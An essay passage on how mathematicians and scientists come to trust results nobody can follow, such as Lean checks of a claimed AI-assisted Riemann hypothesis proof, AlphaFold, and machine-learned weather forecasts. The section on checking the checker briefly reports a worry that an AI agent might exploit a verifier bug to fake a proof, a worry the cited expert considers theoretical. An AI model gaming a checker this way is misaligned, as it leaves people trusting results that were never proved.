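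The successes therefore show that a method can be reliable long before anyone explains it, but not how often unexplained methods are reliable. To estimate that, a historian would also need to count the failures, for both unexplained and explained methods. Modern drug development comes closest to having such a record. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many of the failures were designed to act on a known target.

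## How a computer certifies a proof that nobody has read

Anyone could test one of Heaviside's solutions by putting it back into the original equation. Most theorems can't be tested this way because they cover infinitely many cases, so mathematicians have to check the proof instead. A proof assistant is a program that checks the proof for them. It can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody has read the proof, as long as the theorem means what people think it means and the program is sound.

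### From a statement to a verdict

An ordinary proof skips steps that its readers can fill in. A formal proof leaves nothing out, so someone can check it down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, as Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), but there are so many steps that people generally use software. Lean is the most popular choice among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that earlier users have formalized. A new proof can build on any of them.

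overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces the format with the theorem that 2 equals 2. After the word `theorem` come a name, a colon, the statement, the sign `:=` and the proof. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will process the file but flag the gap. Here is a slightly longer example, the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Int)
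    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb, Int.mul_add]
```

The statement takes up the first three lines. It assumes that m and n are integers, that m is twice some integer a, and that n is twice some integer b (the sign ∃ means "there exists"). It concludes that m + n is twice some integer c. The labels `hm` and `hn` let the proof refer back to the assumptions.

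The proof starts after `by`. The two `obtain` lines take a and b from the assumptions, along with the equations m = 2a and n = 2b. The next line supplies a + b as the integer c, which leaves m + n = 2(a + b) to prove. The last line replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, then uses a library theorem, `Int.mul_add`, to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now 2a + 2b, which completes the proof.

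Lean expands these short instructions into a full proof in which each step applies a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. It then passes the proof to the kernel, a small program that checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Mistakes in the rest of Lean do little harm, since a faulty instruction would produce a proof that the kernel rejects. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the instructions. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far stricter test than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing.

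If the author had proposed a × b instead of a + b, the last line would have failed and Lean would have stopped with an error. A mistake in the statement is harder to catch. If the author had left out the 2s and described an even number as one that equals some integer, every integer would count as even. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of the theorem, still named `even_add_even`, because the sum of two integers is an integer.

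### Proofs too long for their referees

Mathematicians began to argue about unread proofs in 1976, when Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem. They had reduced the problem to nearly two thousand configurations and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof, or could. A traditional proof convinces people who work through it, but here they had to trust that a computer had run correctly, which is closer to trusting an experiment. He compared them to imaginary Martians who accept a theorem as proved because a brilliant mathematician named Simon says it is. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepted it had changed what they meant by a proof.

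Haken was less troubled. He told a congress in Helsinki in 1978 that the computer could also print the complete proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, and asked who wanted to see it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that people had devised and understood the strategy, and that everyone regarded the computer's share of the work as tedious rather than deep.

The program that checked the configurations was still a weak point, because Appel and Haken had written it for this one job and it could have contained errors. In 2004 Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. People then had to trust only Coq's kernel, which they could also test on thousands of other proofs. Kevin Buzzard recalls in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that other mathematicians reacted very little.

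Referees had meanwhile struggled with another long proof. Johannes Kepler had conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, with a computer checking thousands of inequalities. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it and had run out of energy. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

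Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. He and more than twenty colleagues finished it in August 2014. The formal proof settled the referees' doubts, but it took eleven years, and few mathematicians could spend that long on a theorem they already believed. AI has since made formalization much easier. Taylor now uses Lean to check new research papers and offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

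### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that the same number results from multiplying together one factor for each prime, as Dunn explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026):

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

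This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function therefore contains information about how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. Riemann's hypothesis was that all the other zeros have a real part of ½.

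The positions of the zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from the estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is at most about 550. It implies a similar limit for every larger number, and that limit grows only slightly faster than the number's square root.

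Computers had already found more than 12 trillion zeros with a real part of ½ and no exceptions. Number theorists had reason to be careful with evidence that would be overwhelming in most sciences. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to one million, and up to every other number for which anyone has counted them, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low a count for infinitely many larger numbers.

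### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The note came with an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

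Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he and Claude made repeated attempts to get closer to a proof, and that his expertise played a major part. Towards the end, Claude's work went beyond Alpöge's understanding. He wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument drew on practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

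There was no paper to read, because Alpöge considered his English drafts unfit to publish. His note put them at more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he said that the figure was a joke and that his code was full of rubbish, as Imperatrice reports in *« C’était une blague »* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Reading them at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take 625 days.

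### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published a guide to claims that a computer has checked a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is valuable evidence but that AI-written code needs some tests first. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions it poses:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
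2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after Alpöge's release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), and declared full confidence in the proof.

Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis instead of one he wrote himself. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined that definition. It says that every zero of the zeta function, except at the negative even numbers and at s = 1, has real part ½.

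Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this definition by removing one condition at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The exception for s = 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked this exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is not 0, so the exception does not affect whether the hypothesis is true.

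The statements about Dirichlet L-functions, that all zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 have real part ½, were Alpöge's own and had received less scrutiny. Some of these functions also have zeros with real part 0, so the statement would have been false if he had typed ≤ instead of < for the lower bound. A person has to read 24 lines in total, including the list of axioms.

Even those lines depend on definitions further down in Mathlib. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. Its statements match Alpöge's character for character, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions have changed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked the shorter proof, said that nobody had formally confirmed that the two sets of statements were equivalent.

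There is also indirect evidence that the main statement means what it should. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a limit on the sum of a number's divisors. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement had accidentally become trivial, it would have been little help in proving the inequality.

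The code compiles if Lean processes every file without an error. Sutherland compiled it first, then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, and within a day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same raw proof. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* documents a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

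Lean code can redefine familiar names, so a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" might be about something else. To check for this, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared that statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both showed a match.

The volunteers exported the proof as a plain record of its steps, with no code that could run and interfere with the checking. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 declarations in Rubinstein's test and found no errors.

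Some of the slowest runs had not finished when the joint statement appeared. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official comparison tool was still running its kernel stages and Buzzard was waiting for the result. By then five kernels had accepted the proof and none had rejected it. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at about zero.

### A human proof on the same day

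A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page text that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad, another Stanford mathematician, had been studying it closely for months, had sent extensive comments, and thought it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything.

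About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready.

The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, because he had not meant to publish yet and gaps are normal in a draft. But it shows how hard it is to check a long proof by reading. An expert had spent months on 940 pages without settling whether the argument worked. Volunteers took about a day to settle this for a far longer proof, and no one had to follow the argument. Masullo's readers did have the advantage that they could discuss his ideas, and they might rescue some of them even if the proof fails.

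### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI had released a machine-made proof for another famous problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite, within a finite time. The proof showed that it could, at least when an external force acts on the fluid. According to Gamburd's essay, some ten thousand software agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, which has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon after the release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages.

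The Lean code did not certify those pages, according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres summarizes. An AI system can change the argument when it translates a written proof into Lean, and the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, because the kernel accepted the Lean proof. But the kernel did not check the text, so anyone who wants to learn from the 166 pages or reuse a step from them has to check that part separately. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version that could differ from the code.

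A Lean proof can also accompany a paper that people can follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from 20 November by how well people had understood them. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI, had written a readable proof that a singularity can form in an ideal fluid, one without viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also extended the September result to fluids with no external force. Tao found their general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work. The Riemann proof ranked last. All three came with Lean code, so readers could not tell from the formal check how easy each proof would be to understand.

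In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. We would expect this if formal checking catches such errors, but three cases are too few to prove much.

But Lean had not always checked the main result of a paper that came with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. Buzzard did not accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone. The company had said only that the code went with the papers, and he suspected that it had published them before some of the formalizations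 were finished. When he wrote in November, nobody had systematically checked the collection against his four questions.

### Checking the checker

A bug in the kernel is serious if it allows a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single such bug could in principle yield a short "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis or of its negation. For years, Lean users guarded against this by running important proofs through several checkers written by different people. A false proof would get through only if it exploited a bug in every checker.

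Very few serious bugs came to light until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bug discoveries in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people also worried that an AI agent asked to prove a difficult theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, considers this a theoretical concern. He has not seen an agent try it without explicit instructions, and he describes the apparent examples as publicity stunts. Still, nobody could rule out a hidden exploit in 17 million lines by reading them.

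Lean's developers responded by simplifying its logic, which made new checkers easier to write, and by encouraging people to write more. There were 36 by early December. More checkers reduce the risk that one programmer's mistake will matter, but they do not help if the logic they all implement is flawed. To guard against that, Breitner argues, people needed a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement.

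He began on 30 July with a more modest plan. Working with Claude, he modified nanoda to justify each step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The modified checker interpreted every Lean expression as a set, and whenever it simplified one expression into another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have made each accepted proof trustworthy without requiring a proof about the checker as a whole. The modified checker worked on a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it after some weeks.

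His next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers the program itself, so it does not need to justify each step again as it runs. He had just created it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, both accepted that proof, which answered the worries about both Lean's logic and bugs.

The guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a verified checker always has to assume something. Mathematicians who check proofs by hand usually also assume that set theory is consistent.

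## How predictions and designs from opaque models earn trust

Lean's kernel can settle whether a proof is correct. No similar check exists for a claim about a protein, a storm or an unbuilt machine, because its truth depends on the world as well as on logic, so scientists have to compare a model's output with measurements. How much they learn about a new case depends on how many comparisons they can make and how closely the case resembles those they have tested.

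### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold usually predicts it within minutes or hours, using the order of the amino acids and related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's neural network learned to turn such clues into shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. It produces a position for each atom and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of the structure.

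Researchers have tested such programs every two years since 1994 in an experiment called CASP. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories tell the organizers about structures they have measured but not yet published. The organizers release only the amino acid sequences, so competitors can't tune their programs to the measured structures. Research groups then submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements.

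The 2024 round had 101 targets and 110 competing groups. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the best predictions for single proteins had a median score above 90 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their measured positions, averaged over four definitions of "close". They think that for most proteins the remaining disagreement between prediction and measurement is no larger than the error in the measurements. An assessor used predictions to suggest possible improvements to three measured structures. AlphaFold 3, the version released in 2024, did slightly worse than the best competitor, mainly because it produced more poor predictions.

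Other molecules are harder to predict. For complexes of several proteins, the median score for predicting which amino acids touch where the proteins meet was about 0.8 out of 1. Predictions were poor for three of the eight complexes that involved antibodies or similar molecules, probably because an antibody and its target do not evolve together, so they leave no matching changes to compare. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless someone had already measured a related structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mainly to the much smaller number of RNA structures available for training. CASP ran its next round in 2026, and its *17th Community Wide Experiment* schedules the conference for December.

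A biologist who looks up a new protein usually has no measurement to compare with the prediction, so they rely on the confidence score. AlphaFold's opaque network produces both the prediction and the score, so the score needs testing too. In earlier rounds of CASP, such scores were reliable for individual amino acids. In 2024, the best methods could also usually pick out the more accurate models of a complex. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, extended the tests to the confidence scores that programs based on AlphaFold 3 now give for single atoms. A biologist can therefore have evidence about when to trust AlphaFold without knowing how it found the shape. The prediction gives only the finished structure and doesn't show how the chain folds.

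### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long predicted the weather by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. On 25 February 2025 it put a machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. ECMWF trained AIFS first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018 and then on its own analyses (*MAUSAM*, 2025). The model takes in temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Each output becomes the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that such a forecast takes minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional one.

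Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run AIFS as an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts. If the forecasts diverge quickly, the weather is hard to predict. Like AlphaFold's confidence score, the spread between them is useful only if it matches the actual errors, which forecasters can check within days.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found AIFS more accurate than the IFS for the vast majority of the quantities and forecast lengths tested. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a newer version, which also predicts ocean waves, reduced the error in wave height by about 10% compared with ECMWF's operational wave forecasts. This extends the lead time by about one day, so a six-day wave forecast is roughly as accurate as a five-day operational one.

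But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the IFS ensemble substantially better at predicting wind speed ten metres above the ground, at every forecast length. It also cites an earlier comparison in which AIFS was ahead in the tropics and the northern middle and high latitudes but behind in the southern middle and high latitudes. A wind farm operator would therefore learn little from the model's average performance and would need to know how well it predicts wind near the ground in the farm's region.

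Both systems are opaque in Humphreys's sense, since nobody could follow all their calculations. But meteorologists know which equations the IFS solves, and they can look for a faulty one when a forecast fails. They would find only a large set of learned numbers in AIFS. AIFS still depends on physics, though, because ECMWF combines observations with a physics-based model to produce both the training data and the starting conditions for each forecast.

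### Devices designed by algorithm

A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long arms and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a program that searches for better detector layouts. The researchers give it components such as lasers and mirrors, a simulator of how light moves through them, and the range of frequencies in which the detector should be sensitive to waves.

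There are far too many possible layouts to try them all. Many of the choices are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to put a mirror in a certain place, so the program can't improve a design in small steps. The researchers therefore started with a large grid of components and let the program adjust their properties. A mirror that reflects no light is equivalent to no mirror, so the program can remove one gradually by lowering its reflectivity.

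The search produced 50 designs that outperformed existing plans in simulation. The researchers stripped out parts that contributed little. They could then relate some designs to known physics, and in others they found ideas that nobody had explored. They suggest that the approach will work wherever there is a huge number of possibilities, a well-defined goal and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator.

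Anyone can run a finished design through the simulator, so it doesn't matter how opaque the search was. Heaviside's solutions had the same advantage. But a simulator covers only the effects its programmers included, and so far the evidence for these detectors comes from simulation. Radio-frequency chips are easier to test. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described chips with random-looking metal patterns that a neural network helped design. The engineers could manufacture the chips and measure the signals without being able to explain what each part of a pattern did.

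Even a test on real hardware can be too narrow. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a program to evolve a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The program tried thousands of variants on an actual chip and kept the best. The final circuit worked, although some of its components had no connection to the output. When Thompson disabled these components, the circuit worked less well, so they were apparently affecting the rest in a way he had not intended. All the tests had taken place on the same part of one chip in one room, and the circuit became unreliable on a different part of the chip or outside a temperature range of about 10°C.

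### What a good record justifies

Nobody can follow every step of a large computation, so Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, look for other reasons to believe the result. They adapt reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, one of its leading defenders, compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if the machine is reliable, the drinker has reason to expect another good cup, even without knowing how the machine works.

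For Durán and Formanek, past success is only one of four sources of reliability. The second is verification and validation, in which programmers check that a simulation solves its equations correctly and scientists compare its results with measurements. The third is agreement between models built in different ways, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own. Anyone who relies on one of these methods must also be able to give reasons for trusting it. AIFS does well on validation, but nobody can verify it in this way because it has no equations to solve. Durán and Formanek don't provide a way to measure how much each source contributes, so ECMWF can't use their account to work out how much extra validation would make up for the missing verification.

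*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and gives an example in which high accuracy did not justify believing a model's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its performance fell to chance, which suggested that it had not simply memorized the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing someone was a criminal because of their face. Looking inside the network might have shown which features it used, but not whether those features had anything to do with crime.

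Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that scientists often use a network's output to find a hypothesis, which they then test by other means, so they don't need to justify the output itself. For example, mathematicians suspected that two kinds of numbers describing a knot, one geometric and one algebraic, were related. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic number, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection. Three of the geometric quantities mattered most to the predictions. The mathematicians used them to write a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the new version without relying on the network.

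His other example is a network that predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks. It scored 0.85 on the same scale as before, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all of the predictions. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later reached 0.85 with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. The network was unnecessarily complicated, but this did not undermine the physical finding, which had its own evidence.

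The detector designs also fit this pattern, because physicists can treat each one as a proposal and test it. AlphaFold's predictions often don't, and Duede puts protein prediction on the other side of his distinction because the network's output is itself the finding. In such cases, he thinks past accuracy usually falls short of what a scientific field requires. Durán thinks it can be enough if other signs of reliability support it. Practice falls somewhere in between. One biologist may use a predicted structure to choose the next experiment, while another who publishes an argument that depends on the same structure needs much better evidence for it.

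Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether an opaque model can help people understand the phenomenon it predicts. She argues that the main obstacle is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
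- Another predicts many different diseases from patients' medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the causes of disease.
- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

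The comparison is a good argument that opacity alone doesn't decide how much people can learn from a model. But Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan credits such models with explaining too much. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats them as highly idealized toy models, like a checkerboard on which simple rules produce segregated neighbourhoods. Jensen replies that they are closer to what physicists call phenomenological models, which can be well supported by data without giving the cause of the regularity they describe. This seems right for AlphaFold. Biologists have overwhelming evidence that the sequence largely determines the shape, but a correct prediction doesn't show which forces produced the shape.

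### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler's ellipses are a phenomenological model of this kind, and Newton's law of gravity explains why planets follow them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, the predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum). Then they trained the same network a little further, to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law says that this force is

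F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

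That method had an advantage, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data, which left the network to infer only the effect of distance, but it still failed. They also tried three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with mostly poor results. But each model was given only five solar systems, the prompt did not mention forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

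Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that design choices explained much of the failure. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. In Newton's physics, two are enough if the time between them, Δt, is short:

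next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. When the network had access to only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it had access to 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The network had apparently learned something like Newton's method with a short memory and something like Kepler's with a long one.

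The version with the long memory made better predictions because it could average out noise over many points, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. That would be fine for following a single planet around a single star. But a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse. An engineer who knows the force law can account for this by adding the engine's thrust to the star's gravity, but the shapes of past orbits alone don't give the engineer a force to add the thrust to.

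Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it. They also knew in advance that the answer was Newton's law, which led them to try a memory of two positions and to look for forces inside the network. Scientists studying an unknown law would not have either hint.

### Beyond the training data

Protein models show a similar weakness. Some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and AlphaFold has predicted both for a number of them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites tests which suggest that it mostly memorized these shapes from its training data. It succeeded for only one of seven proteins outside the training set. The review also criticizes the tests of SimpleFold, a newer model from Apple. SimpleFold missed the alternative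 shapes of two well-known switching proteins, which AlphaFold-based methods can predict, but the tests did not reveal this because they compared whole structures.

Newer models predict how a protein binds to a drug or another small molecule. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, lists cases in which such models still put the molecule in its usual place after researchers had altered the protein to disrupt the binding site. He also examined the range of shapes that one of them, Boltz-2, can produce, including those that ordinary runs would seldom show. Many of the movements made physical sense, but the model too strongly favoured shapes close to those in its training data. He concludes that it has learned some physics and also memorized examples. This would explain how the same kind of model can score well in CASP and fail badly on an altered protein.

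In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong hurricanes and typhoons from the training data of a machine-learned weather model, then tested it on some of the strongest ones. It consistently predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model did better there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. It is therefore not always obvious what falls outside a model's training range, because a storm that is the first of its strength in one region can still resemble storms the model has seen in another.

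### When testing can replace explanation

Testing can take the place of explanation if tests are cheap, feedback is frequent, conditions stay much the same and people can recover from errors. Weather forecasting comes closest to meeting these conditions. Weather stations and satellites already collect the data, so every forecast can be checked within about two weeks at little extra cost. ECMWF also still runs its physics-based model, the IFS, which forecasters can compare with the machine-learning model, AIFS, and fall back on. The main worry is unusual weather, because there are few past cases and some errors can't be undone, such as failing to evacuate a city before a hurricane.

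Checking a single predicted protein structure may take months of laboratory work. CASP tests about a hundred targets every two years, while AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, most of which nobody will ever measure. Biologists can work with unchecked predictions because the known proteins change little from year to year and an error usually leads only to a failed experiment. They also have a confidence score that shows where to be careful, though it is less reliable for altered proteins and those that switch shape.

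Frequent feedback can still miss a whole class of errors. Suppose a company uses a model to choose which compounds to make and test as possible drugs. If the model overestimates a compound, the chemists will soon find out. If it wrongly rejects a good one, they will never make it, and the mistake will not appear in the model's record. The company can find these mistakes only by occasionally testing compounds that the model has rejected.

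A gravitational-wave observatory meets almost none of the conditions. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years to build, so physicists can't build all 50 designs to see which work. They can test components in the lab and compare several simulators, but they would also want to know why a design should work before paying for it.

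## Whether machine results resemble the older unexplained methods

Physicists can wait for an explanation before they build an observatory, but surgeons in 1846 used ether without knowing how it worked, and their patients were much better off. If the surgeons were right, perhaps scientists should treat a well-tested machine result like any other well-tested result, even if it is unexplained.

### The argument from precedent

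If surgeons had waited to learn how ether works before using it, they would still have been operating on conscious patients in the 1970s. Heidari and Mohseni, who want humans to keep leading research, similarly acknowledge that if AI could find a cure years sooner, more people would die if research had to stay human-led. They would let doctors use such a cure once trials had shown that it worked, while researchers looked for an explanation. Scientists have used opaque tools before. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites earlier work on climate models, which are partly opaque even to the people who build them.

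Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence in a 1985 paper titled *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that a person without evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reasons to think someone else has good reasons to believe it, even if they could never understand that other person's evidence. Hardwig himself, for example, believed in relativity, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported his belief.

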